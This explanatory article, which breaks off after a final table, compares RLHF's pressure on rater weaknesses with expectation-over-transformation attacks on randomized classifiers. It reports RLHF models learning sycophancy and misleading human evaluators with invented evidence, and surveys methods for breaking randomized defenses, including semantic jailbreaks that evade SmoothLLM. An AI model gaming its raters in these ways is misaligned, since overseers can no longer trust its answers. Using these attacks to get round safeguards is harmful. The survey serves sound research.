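# Optimizing against many noisy, differing raters, compared with attacking randomized classifiers

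## How does training on human ratings put pressure on the raters' weaknesses?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, after its initial training on large amounts of text, to produce responses that people prefer. Developers collect people's judgments of the model's responses, then change the model so that it more often gives the kinds of response people favored. The method suits qualities such as tone, politeness and harmlessness because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

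Raters make mistakes and differ in taste and knowledge, so training optimizes a model against unpredictable judgments. Engineers have deliberately randomized some image classifiers to make them harder to attack, but attackers have beaten many of them with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimizes an input against the classifier's average output. How closely the two cases resemble each other depends on how training uses the raters' judgments.

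### One round of training

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions can change and recommends checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer. A preference label records the prompt x, the winning response y and the losing response y′, but not the reason for the choice. When several raters have judged the same responses, developers may first combine their judgments, for instance by majority vote. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes this step from the rest of the process.

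Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, a network that predicts which responses raters will favour. They usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects scores to choices:

P(rater chooses y over y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

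The function σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the better-scored response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Only differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every response would not change any probability. The formula has no term for the rater's identity, so it treats all labels as coming from one common preference. Liu and colleagues call this assumption homogeneous feedback, and real groups of raters do not meet it.

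In the last stage developers optimize the policy, which is the language model itself, against the score. In reinforcement learning the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts probability towards whatever scored well. Because the score is only an estimate, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref:

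maximize E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. The ideal solution multiplies each response's old probability by e^(r/τ), then rescales all the probabilities by the same factor so that they sum to one. With τ at 0.5, a one-point advantage in score multiplies a response's odds against its rival by about 7.4.

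Best-of-n sampling gets a similar effect without changing the model. The developer draws n responses and keeps the one that scores highest. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator for research on such methods, used n = 1,024 as its standard setting. The divergence from the starting model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand draws and only about 10 for sixty thousand. A third family of methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the labels. It uses the same penalized objective and the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it depends in the same way on what raters happen to choose.

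### Where the score and the quality part ways

A reward model is an imperfect copy of its raters, and optimizing hard against it exploits the imperfections. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. This second stage, in which the reward model's score rises while the intended quality falls, is called overoptimization. In these experiments, adding a KL penalty only had the effect of stopping optimization earlier, though the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

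The experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and asked how far to optimize given the amount of data. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

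More labels fix only one of the two faults. Both studies define the gold model's verdict as the truth, so a reward model that copied it perfectly could not be overoptimized. Human raters' verdicts are not true by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a second problem that their design leaves out, in which raters choose what only appears to be what they want. Their example is a robotic hand that, after training on human feedback, merely looked to its judges as if it was grasping a ball. In such a case, the reward model may be entirely accurate about its raters, and training goes wrong because the model reproduces their mistakes.

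### Exploits and adversarial examples

From here on, an exploit is a feature of a response that raises approval without raising the quality that approval should track. Researchers often use the broader term "reward hacking". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also applies that term to gaming software tests and tampering with the environment in which a program runs.

Research on classifiers describes a closely related problem. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make a network misclassify an image with a hardly perceptible change, which they found by maximizing the network's error. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".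 *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of two pictures of a panda that look identical to the human eye, where a network recognizes one and gives a wrong answer for the other. Szegedy and colleagues also found that the same change could fool a different network trained on different images. Raters may likewise share weaknesses, and the shared ones turn out to matter most.

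NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies attacks partly by what the attacker knows. CADE's summary, *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, describes a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as having only limited access. Reinforcement learning on human ratings is closer to the black-box end. The algorithm uses the scores of sampled responses and does not need access to the reward model's inner workings or the raters' thinking. The raters influence it only through labels they have already given.

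### Selection without intent

RLHF can exploit raters' weaknesses without an attacker. Suppose 10% of a model's responses contain a touch of flattery, flattery adds one point to the score, and the responses are otherwise alike. The optimized policy flatters in 45% of its responses when τ is 0.5, and in 86% when τ is 0.25. The procedure makes high-scoring responses more common, including the flattering ones, without anyone or anything representing the idea of deceiving a rater.

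In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in general that a behaviour becomes more frequent under the penalized objective exactly when it correlates positively, among the starting model's own responses, with the weight e^(r/τ). Best-of-n follows a similar rule, with a power of the response's rank in place of the exponential. Both weights are much larger for the highest-scoring responses, so a few flattering responses with extreme scores can outweigh many honest ones with good scores. The proof also shows that there is almost nothing to amplify when the starting model almost never shows the behaviour.

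They then looked at sycophancy, or endorsing a user's mistaken belief. For each test question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-n selection made the model more sycophantic on those questions as n grew, and less so on the others. Optimization therefore amplifies whatever bias the ratings contain, whether towards flattery or against it.

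Those tests used reward models as judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the optimized responses. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters, small by present standards, with ordinary RLHF and no instruction to mislead. In one experiment, the model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. After training, human approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

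The reward model in that experiment had learned from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, but the people the trained model misled were 35 evaluators hired through a freelance marketplace. A quirk of the first group was unlikely to carry over to the second, so the training had probably found something that misleads readers in general. The evaluators had only three minutes per question, though, and readers with more time might have been misled less often.

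### Four parts of a rating

To say which weaknesses training can reach, it helps to split a rating into parts. Let a_j(y) be the approval that rater j gives to response y on one occasion:

a_j(y) = q(y) + c(y) + u_j(y) + e

The answer about the South African president illustrates all four terms, with invented figures on a ten-point scale. Its quality q(y), which depends on its being correct and useful, is 6. Suppose its closing advice to check a recent source makes it look more carefully researched than it is, and readers on average give it one point too many for this. That point is the shared error c(y), the part of the raters' error that remains after averaging over the whole population. Rater j finds such advice tiresome and always marks it down by 1.5 relative to other people. This is the lasting deviation u_j(y), which by definition averages zero over the population. Today the rater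 is also tired and skims, which lowers the rating by another half point. This is the momentary noise e, which also averages zero. The rater's approval is therefore 6 + 1 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 5.

Variation in e is rater noise, and variation in u_j from person to person is rater heterogeneity. In their simulator, Dubois and colleagues used 13 differently configured artificial raters to imitate lasting differences between people, and reversed a quarter of the labels at random to imitate momentary noise.

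Averaging treats the parts unequally. If the same rater judges the answer again and again, e fades but u_j stays. If m raters drawn at random from the population give one rating each, the average is

q(y) + c(y) + (1/m) · Σ (u_j(y) + e_j)

and the variance of the last term, for independent raters, is the variance of a single rater's u_j + e divided by m. With standard deviations of 1.5 for u_j and 1 for e, one rating strays from the population average by about 1.8 points, the mean of a hundred ratings by 0.18 and the mean of ten thousand by 0.018. The average settles on q + c, in this case 7, and the undeserved point is as large as it was at the start. (Labels record choices and not approvals, which complicates the average but does not bring the raters' shared error any nearer to zero.)

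The same split appears when language models do the rating. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), on models that rate work tasks for their exposure to AI, separates momentary, rater-specific and common deviations, and notes that a panel's ratings cannot be used to separate the common part from the true value. In *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of models that simulate human users, the simulators shared 58% of the total error variance, and the disagreement among them did not reveal the shared part. Neither the figure nor the argument transfers directly to people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest one way shared error could arise among human raters. Passing moods that are independent and balanced behave like ordinary label noise, but if working conditions keep most raters under strain for months, their judgments may shift in one direction, and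 averaging will preserve the shift. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, without measurements.

Calling c an error assumes a standard of quality that the raters can miss together. The status of u_j is less clear, because it can include both factual mistakes, such as believing that Zuma is still president, and tastes, such as a dislike of cautionary advice. Coyne argues that whether a rater's disagreement counts as an error depends on the raters' role. If they stand in for the developers, a departure from the developers' view is a mistake to correct. If they have authority as representatives of the public, expressing disagreement is part of their role. Averaging removes u_j in both cases, but in the second case this means removing the wishes of particular people.

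Individual raters are hard to predict. An argument that persuades one may not persuade another, and the same person may decide differently tomorrow. Does that unpredictability protect raters against a process that optimizes for their collective approval?

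## How does an attack on the average defeat a randomized classifier?

For a few years, unpredictability appeared to protect image classifiers. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, uses the classifier's gradient, which gives how much the error would change if each pixel were slightly brighter. The attacker shifts each pixel in the direction that raises the error, computes a new gradient from the altered image, and repeats. After each step, the attacker reduces the total change if needed to keep it small enough for people to overlook. This attack works well when the classifier computes its answer the same way every time.

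Randomized defenses make the classifier process the same picture differently on each run. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several. One resized each picture from 299 pixels across to a random width of up to 330, then added a random border to bring it to 331. Another, stochastic activation pruning, switched off randomly chosen units in the network on every run. A pixel change that hurts the classifier after one resizing may help it after the next, because the pixels line up differently with the network's filters. An attacker who computes the gradient on one draw, meaning one outcome of the random choices, therefore gets directions that can be wrong for the next draw.

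The designers of the resizing defense tried to overcome this by attacking a small, fixed set of resizing patterns together. Their classifier still got 32.8% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack right. They considered covering many more patterns "computationally impossible", but it turned out to take fairly little computation.

### Expectation over transformation

The solution came from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), in which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues set out to make physical objects that a classifier would misclassify from any angle. A pattern computed for one view usually stopped working when the camera moved, so they developed expectation over transformation, which optimizes the pattern's average effect over many views.

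Let t be a random transformation drawn from a distribution T, and let L(t(x′)) be the classifier's error on the altered image x′ after that transformation. The attacker looks for the x′ within the budget that maximizes

F(x′) = E[L(t(x′))]

where E is the average over T, with each transformation weighted by its probability. The original version maximized the log-probability of a chosen wrong label and subtracted a penalty for visible changes, which it also averaged over the transformations.

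Each answer from the classifier is random, but F is an ordinary fixed function, so the attacker can climb it. Suppose T contains transformations t₁, t₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Then F is the weighted sum Σ pᵢ L(tᵢ(x′)), and since the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives,

∇F(x′) = Σ pᵢ ∇L(tᵢ(x′)) = E[∇L(t(x′))]

The gradient of the average is the average of the gradients. The same holds for continuous ranges of transformations under mild smoothness conditions. The attacker can therefore estimate ∇F without ever computing F, by drawing k transformations and averaging their gradients:

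ĝ = (1/k) · Σ ∇L(tⱼ(x′)), for j = 1 to k

The attacker takes a small step along ĝ, draws k new transformations and repeats. The estimate is correct on average for any k, even k = 1. As with independent ratings, averaging k samples divides the variance by k, so quadrupling k halves the typical error. Errors from successive steps also partly cancel, because each step uses new draws. A 100-step attack with ten samples per step uses 1,000 transformations.

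A toy example shows how averaging gradients can find a direction that no single draw's gradient gives. The image has two pixels, and there are three equally likely transformations, A, B and C. The right label leads by 0.3 under each, and the classifier errs if the lead drops below zero. The gradients, which here measure how fast increasing each pixel cuts the lead, are (1, 2) under A, (1, −2) under B and (−1, 0) under C. The attacker may move the image a total distance of 1.

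| Direction the attacker follows | Lead under A | Lead under B | Lead under C | Share of draws fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Gradient from A | −1.94 | 1.64 | 0.75 | 1/3 |
| Gradient from B | 1.64 | −1.94 | 0.75 | 1/3 |
| Gradient from C | 1.30 | 1.30 | −0.70 | 1/3 |
| Average gradient | −0.70 | −0.70 | 1.30 | 2/3 |

Every pair of gradients conflicts, so a step that fools the classifier under one transformation makes it harder to fool under the other two. The average gradient is (1/3, 0), because the large opposing effects on the second pixel cancel and leave a smaller effect on the first pixel that A and B share. An attacker who changes only the first pixel fools the classifier on two draws out of three.

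The example also shows why the number of samples matters. The average gradient has length 0.33, but a single-draw gradient typically misses it by about 1.9. The attacker needs 32 samples to bring the typical error down to the length of the average gradient, and 800 to bring it down to a fifth of that length. An attacker needs many more samples when the draws disagree strongly and have little in common.

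Athalye and colleagues tried the method on a thousand photographs, with random rescaling, rotation, brightness changes, noise and shifts. On average, the classifier gave an altered photograph the wrong label they had chosen under 96.4% of the random transformations. They also 3D-printed a turtle, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from various viewpoints. Wider ranges of transformation generally required larger changes to the image.

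### The early defenses under attack

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then used this method on the randomized defenses. They assumed an attacker who knows the network, the defense and the distribution of its random choices, but not which choices it will make when classifying the image. For the resizing defense, they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabeled the image ten times out of ten. Accuracy still fell from the 32.8% its designers had reported to zero, with no pixel changed by more than about 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The classifier also gave every attacked image the wrong label they had chosen for it.

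The original tests of stochastic activation pruning used only a single gradient step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used many steps, with ten samples per step, and cut its accuracy to 9% at about half that budget and to zero at the full budget. A third group of defenses cropped images at random, dropped random pixels and filled them in again, or rebuilt the image from pieces of clean images. The strongest had kept over 60% accuracy in its designers' tests, but its accuracy also fell to zero. Some of the transformations had no usable gradient, so the team combined averaging with an approximation that treated the transformation as leaving the image unchanged.

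The averaging method also worked on a harder task, against networks that label every pixel of a scene. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) put random JPEG compression, blurring, colour jitter or conversion to grey in front of one such network. Each transformation substantially weakened an attack that ignored it. Most of this benefit disappeared when the attack averaged gradients over 10 sampled transformations at each step. Compression and blurring still helped marginally, but colour jitter and grey conversion gave no extra protection.

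### The Barrage of Random Transforms

The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a more elaborate defense from 2019, picks from about 30 kinds of image transformation, sets their strengths at random and applies them in random order. Its designers tested it with an attack that took the transformations into account, and reported accuracy under attack 24 times as high as that of earlier defenses.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that this attack used poor gradients. The designers had trained a small network to imitate each transformation, then computed gradients through the imitation. Each output pixel of such a network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, but cropping an image 224 pixels wide moves its contents much further. The designers had also trained the imitations on untouched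 pictures, although during the attack each one received a picture already altered by other transformations. With several imitations in a row, one bad gradient could spoil the gradient of the whole chain.

The team measured the difference on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. They averaged over draws in every attack and changed only how they computed the gradients. The target was a version of BaRT whose transformations all had exact gradients. Its accuracy fell to 65.3% when the attack used the imitation networks and to 26.1% when it used the exact gradients. Even computing gradients as if the transformations did nothing worked better than using the imitations, reducing accuracy to 41.3%. Averaging could not correct the imitations' errors because those errors recurred from draw to draw.

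They next tuned a defense of this kind to be as strong as they could, using only transformations with exact gradients. The defended model's accuracy was 89.0% without an attack, 70.8% under ordinary expectation over transformation, and 6.3% under an attack with a better optimizer. The better optimizer averaged the network's raw scores over draws before computing the error, gave more weight to gradients through the network's shortcut connections, and carried momentum from one step to the next. The objective was still an average over the same random transformations. The optimizer mainly changed the variance of the gradient estimates and how well the attack coped with it. The attack took more than a thousand steps to level off, so a short test would have missed much of its effect.

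Results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, were less one-sided. The tuned defense kept 29.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 45.3% for a conventional network without randomness that was trained on adversarial examples. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked the original BaRT on CIFAR-10, including the transformations without exact gradients. Their combination of averaging and momentum left 3.4% accuracy when the defense applied one transformation, 15% with five and 43.5% with ten. Longer chains may protect better, or they may just make the gradients noisier and harder to approximate. The BaRT re-evaluation gives reason to suspect that better optimization would lower the 43.5% figure.

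### What averaging requires

The attacker must sample from the distribution that the classifier will use, and that distribution must not change during the attack. Arnab and colleagues tested attacks that sampled from a different distribution. Alterations optimized against random compression or blurring carried over poorly to a network that applied random grey conversion or colour jitter. Those optimized against grey conversion carried over best. Keeping the distribution secret can therefore help the defender, but they objected to relying on secrecy, citing the cryptographic principle that a system should remain secure when everything except its key is public.

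The attacker also needs enough samples, and how many is enough depends on the defense. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reported no significant gain beyond 10 samples per step. In *DRIFT* (2025), which tested another stochastic defense, going from 5 samples to 20 lowered accuracy by about 6 points at the smallest budget and by about 19 at larger ones. Going from 10 to 20 still made a clear difference at the largest budget. More randomness also means the attacker needs more steps. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), doubling the magnitude of one defense's randomness raised the steps needed for the same level of success from 45 to 140.

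This extra work slows an attacker down but doesn't necessarily stop the attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a defense is no more robust just because breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Their argument is strongest when the attacker has a copy of the classifier and can run it at will, and weaker when every draw requires a query to someone else's system.

Finally, the attack needs a single alteration that works on many draws. If each draw has different weaknesses and no permitted alteration works on most draws, F has no high point, however accurately the attacker estimates its gradient. Some stochastic ensembles keep part of their robustness for this reason.

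### Randomized defenses in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests mostly show the same pattern. *T-VSS* (2026) evaluated defenses for models that match images with text. Each defense processes several randomly altered views of an image. Against an attack that averaged gradients over the random alterations, every defense tested, including the paper's own, stayed below 8% accuracy on one standard model. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also found its own method vulnerable. The method gives more weight to the random views it judges reliable, but under the averaging attack it did about as well as a plain mean of the views. The rule for combining the views made little difference because the views themselves were vulnerable.

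Attackers who see only a classifier's scores can also average them by sending the same image several times. In tests reported in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), such an attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one older random defense and about 70% of the time against two others. The paper's own defense, which multiplies the scores by a random factor, resisted the attack better, and widening the factor's range forced the attacker to send more queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) instead distorts the scores in a consistent direction, so an attacker who averages repeated answers converges on the distorted score.

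The best-known randomized defense for language models is SmoothLLM, which guards against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse). It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the resulting answers amount to a jailbreak. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains, the random changes are likely to hit the text the attacker added, which on average tends to disable the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) states the underlying assumption that an attack fails once at least some number k of its characters change.

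Many attacks depend on exact wording, but some do not. In *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), SmoothLLM cut the success rates of two existing attacks from 76% and 90% to between 48% and 78%, depending on the attack and the kind of random change. An attack that relied on the prompt's meaning still succeeded at least 96% of the time. Changing a few characters rarely destroys that meaning, so such a prompt works on most random draws from the start.

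Some defenses still have high reported accuracy under averaging attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) claims 76.1% accuracy for a randomized network on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.8% without an attack. The test used 100 steps and five samples per step. The claim needs an independent test with more samples and lower-variance gradients, because Sitawarin and colleagues' tuned defense also kept its accuracy above 70% under ordinary averaging until a better optimizer reduced it to 6%.

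Too few draws can also make a defense look weaker than it is. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) found that checking an altered image against a single draw gave unstable results, even when the attack had used 20 samples per step, so it checks each image on 50 draws. Rechecking another attack's images this way gave substantially higher accuracy than the original test.

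The hardest current case is diffusion purification, which adds random noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to clean it up before classification. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) measured 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that ignored the randomness and 59.3% under one that averaged over random draws of the noise. When the classifier and the attacker used the same fixed draw, accuracy fell to 23.7%. Attacks computed for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging raised the correlation with the best attack on a given draw to only 0.17.

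Yuezhang and Wei conclude that most of the apparent robustness comes from the attacker's difficulty finding good directions. The 23.7% figure, however, assumes an attacker who knows the draw in advance, which an attacker normally would not. For other attackers, what matters is how far below 59.3% a better search over many draws could push accuracy. Earlier evaluations of a similar defense had already reduced accuracy to about 46% by averaging full gradients. Yuezhang and Wei expect attacks using many more samples to do more damage, but they did not run any.

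## When does randomness protect a classifier?

Even an attacker who averages perfectly can fail if the random draws have different weaknesses. The simplest example is a stochastic ensemble, a set of classifiers from which the defender draws one at random for each query. Suppose it has two members, A and B, which both label a photograph correctly, and the attacker knows one small alteration that fools A and another that fools B.

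If the defender always uses A, the attacker always succeeds. If the defender tosses a fair coin and no alteration fools both members, the attacker has to guess which member will come up and succeeds half the time. A biased coin protects less. If A comes up 70% of the time, the attacker aims at A and succeeds 70% of the time. If some alteration fools both members, the coin toss makes no difference, because the attacker uses that alteration and succeeds every time.

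### Retries and averages

The 50% figure applies to a single try. If an alteration works on a share s of draws, the chance of at least one success in N independent tries is 1 − (1 − s)^N. When s is one half, that chance is 99.9% for ten tries. An alteration that works on only 1% of draws has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe the advantage an attacker gains by submitting the same image repeatedly. They call it the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker needs to see only the resulting label. They tested this on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on the label. One version drew fresh noise for every query, and the other reused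 the same noise. Even with 100 copies per vote, repeated tries helped the attacker against fresh noise but not against reused noise. This advantage depends on being able to query the classifier with little effort and no risk, so an attacker who gets locked out after one failure doesn't have it.

Retries help an attacker who needs only one success, such as getting one piece of malware past a filter, but they don't help an optimizer that maximizes average success. Ten tries with a 50% chance of success still average 50%, which is already half the maximum reward. Limiting the number of tries, the obvious defense against a persistent attacker, doesn't change this average.

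### When a mixture beats its best member

In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly how much a random draw gains. They measure a classifier's risk, which is its average error rate when the attacker picks the worst permitted alteration of each input without knowing the draw. For a mixture of classifiers,

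risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap

The name comes from matching pennies, a game in which two players secretly choose heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices match. At a given input, the gap is the share of members that the attacker can fool individually, minus the largest share that a single alteration fools at once. In the coin-toss example, the gap is 100% − 50% = 50% when different alterations fool the two members, and zero when one alteration fools both.

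The mixture therefore beats its best member exactly when the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk. Suppose A has a risk of 20% and B has a risk of 30%. An equal mixture has an average risk of 25%, so the average gap must exceed 5 points. For an equal pair, the average gap is half the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either member but not both at once, so more than 10% of inputs must be of this kind for the mixture to beat A. If B's risk were 40% or more, no weighting of the two could beat A alone, because A is vulnerable on too few inputs for the gap to make up the difference. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) had already treated the two-member case in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*.

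Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four data points in which no single straight-line classifier has a risk below 1/3, but an equal mixture of two has a risk of 1/4. By contrast, mixing classifiers with parallel boundaries never beats the best one, because whenever two of them are vulnerable at the same input, one alteration fools both.

### When a deterministic classifier does as well

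A mixture can beat all its members and still be unnecessary, because a deterministic classifier outside the ensemble may do just as well. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that one always exists when there are only two labels, say "cat" and "dog". The defender works out the probability that the random classifier would answer "cat" and gives that answer whenever the probability exceeds a fixed threshold. Against any threshold, an attacker with a picture of a cat does best by pushing this probability as low as possible, so the same attack is best against all of them. Choosing the threshold at random would reproduce the random classifier, whose risk is therefore an average of the risks at fixed thresholds, and the best fixed threshold has at most that risk.

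Suppose the attacker can fool either A or B on every picture, but never both at once. The coin toss then gets half of all pictures wrong. A low threshold means answering "cat" if either member does, which gets every cat right and every dog wrong. If 60% of the pictures show cats, this rule gets only 40% wrong.

The defender may not be able to use such a rule, though. Combining two straight-line classifiers this way gives a bent boundary, which a defender restricted to straight lines cannot have. The rule also requires running every member on every query, while a random draw runs only one.

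The proof does not hold for three or more labels, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite an example in which a random classifier does strictly better than any deterministic one. Their later paper, *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025), also concludes that randomization can be crucial when there are many labels.

### When attacks have a cost

The two-label result also assumes that the attacker incurs no penalty for altering an input. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues add a small penalty to represent computing effort or the risk of detection. They prove that, with this penalty, no pairing of a fixed classifier with a fixed attack is stable. The best attack moves only inputs near the classifier's boundary, and the defender can respond by changing the labels it assigns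 in that region, which makes a different attack best.

They also prove that a defender can improve on any fixed classifier by occasionally drawing a second one, chosen as the best response to the attack on the first. Suppose the attacker gains 1 for fooling the classifier and loses 0.2 for altering an input. Against the first classifier alone, a successful attack yields 0.8. If the defender draws the second classifier 10% of the time, the same attack works only 90% of the time and yields 0.7 on average. Exploiting the second classifier's own weaknesses would succeed only 10% of the time, too rarely to make up for the loss of 0.2. If altering inputs carried no penalty, the attacker would exploit those weaknesses too, which could cancel the defender's improvement.

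Pinot and colleagues tested this by training one network on adversarial examples, then a second on images altered to fool the first. Their mixture chose between the two at random, using the second 20% of the time. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack was 55%, compared with 42% for a single network trained on adversarial examples. Their attack maximized the two networks' average loss (a smooth measure of error), which they could compute exactly without sampling.

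### Why attacking the average loss can miss

The attacker wants to maximize the share of draws that give a wrong answer. Maximizing the average loss may not achieve this, even when the average is exact, as Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. The loss rises even when an image only moves closer to a classifier's boundary, so the attack may move the image closer to several boundaries without crossing any.

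A randomized classifier for two-pixel images might pick classifier A or B with equal probability. A fails if the first pixel rises by more than 0.8, B fails if the second one does, and the attacker may move the image a total distance of 1. Putting the whole distance into the first pixel fools A, so the attack succeeds on half the draws. But the gradient of the average loss points diagonally, and following it raises each pixel by 0.71, which fools neither classifier. With the usual logarithmic loss, the diagonal move has the higher average loss, 0.65 against 0.58, so a better optimizer of that loss would still choose it.

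Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack goes through the ensemble's members one at a time. For each member, it tries a step that would push the image over that member's nearest boundary, and discards the step if it would raise the ensemble's average accuracy. They prove that for linear classifiers with two labels, if every member starts out correct and a harmful alteration exists, the attack always finds one, though not necessarily the most harmful one.

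They retrained mixtures by Pinot and colleagues' method and tested them against both the attack on the average loss and the new attack. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, the mixture's accuracy was 61.1% under the attack on the average loss and 40.7% under the new attack. The first network of the pair, used alone, had 45.7% accuracy. The mixture was also worse than the single network in every other combination of network, dataset and attack budget in their main comparisons. When they varied the probability of drawing each network, the best choice was always to use only the first network.

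Simple arithmetic would have revealed the error. The mixture used the first network about 90% of the time, and the attacker could fool that network on 54.3% of images. On those images, the mixture could be right at most about 10% of the time. Attacking the first network alone would therefore have left at most about 51% accuracy, so 61.1% was impossible.

Optimizing the average better did not help here, though it had been enough against Sitawarin and colleagues' tuned defense. Restarting the attack from ten random points and keeping the result with the highest average loss left accuracy slightly higher, at about 63%.

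### Poor transfer does not prove separate weaknesses

Defenders often check whether classifiers have separate weaknesses by testing whether an input altered to fool one also fools another. Rathbun and colleagues tested eight defenses this way and found that, on average, only 21.6% of images altered to fool one defense also fooled another. They therefore chose among defenses at random, and report accuracy gains of 37.3% on CIFAR-10 over all the single defenses they tested.

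Low transfer is only weak evidence that A and B have separate weaknesses, because an alteration aimed only at A was not chosen to fool B. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each was right about 87% of the time on images altered to fool another, though attacks aimed at a network itself defeated it completely. A random draw among the three kept 43.4% accuracy under the attack on the average loss, but only 14.9% under the attack that Dbouk and Shanbhag developed. Some alterations did fool several networks at once, but the transfer test and the attack on the average loss missed most of them. To show that weaknesses are separate, a defender has to search directly for an alteration that fools as many networks as possible.

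### Noise and the classifier's tolerance of it

Adding random noise to an image also creates a kind of ensemble, with one member for each possible noise pattern. But the members all share one network, which developers usually train to give the same answer whatever the noise. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argue that this training removes the protection. They call a classifier invariant if the defense's random changes never alter its answer. An attacker can ignore the randomness when attacking a perfectly invariant classifier.

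The proof of the trade-off covers a simple case in which each input is a single number. One class is centred on +1 and the other on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier predicts the class from the input's sign. The defense adds random noise with an average of 1, which shifts the inputs as well as scattering them. The table applies the proof's formulas to noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can move each input by 0.5.

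| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise, old boundary | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise, boundary moved to suit it | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Majority vote over many noisy copies | 84% | 69% | 82% |

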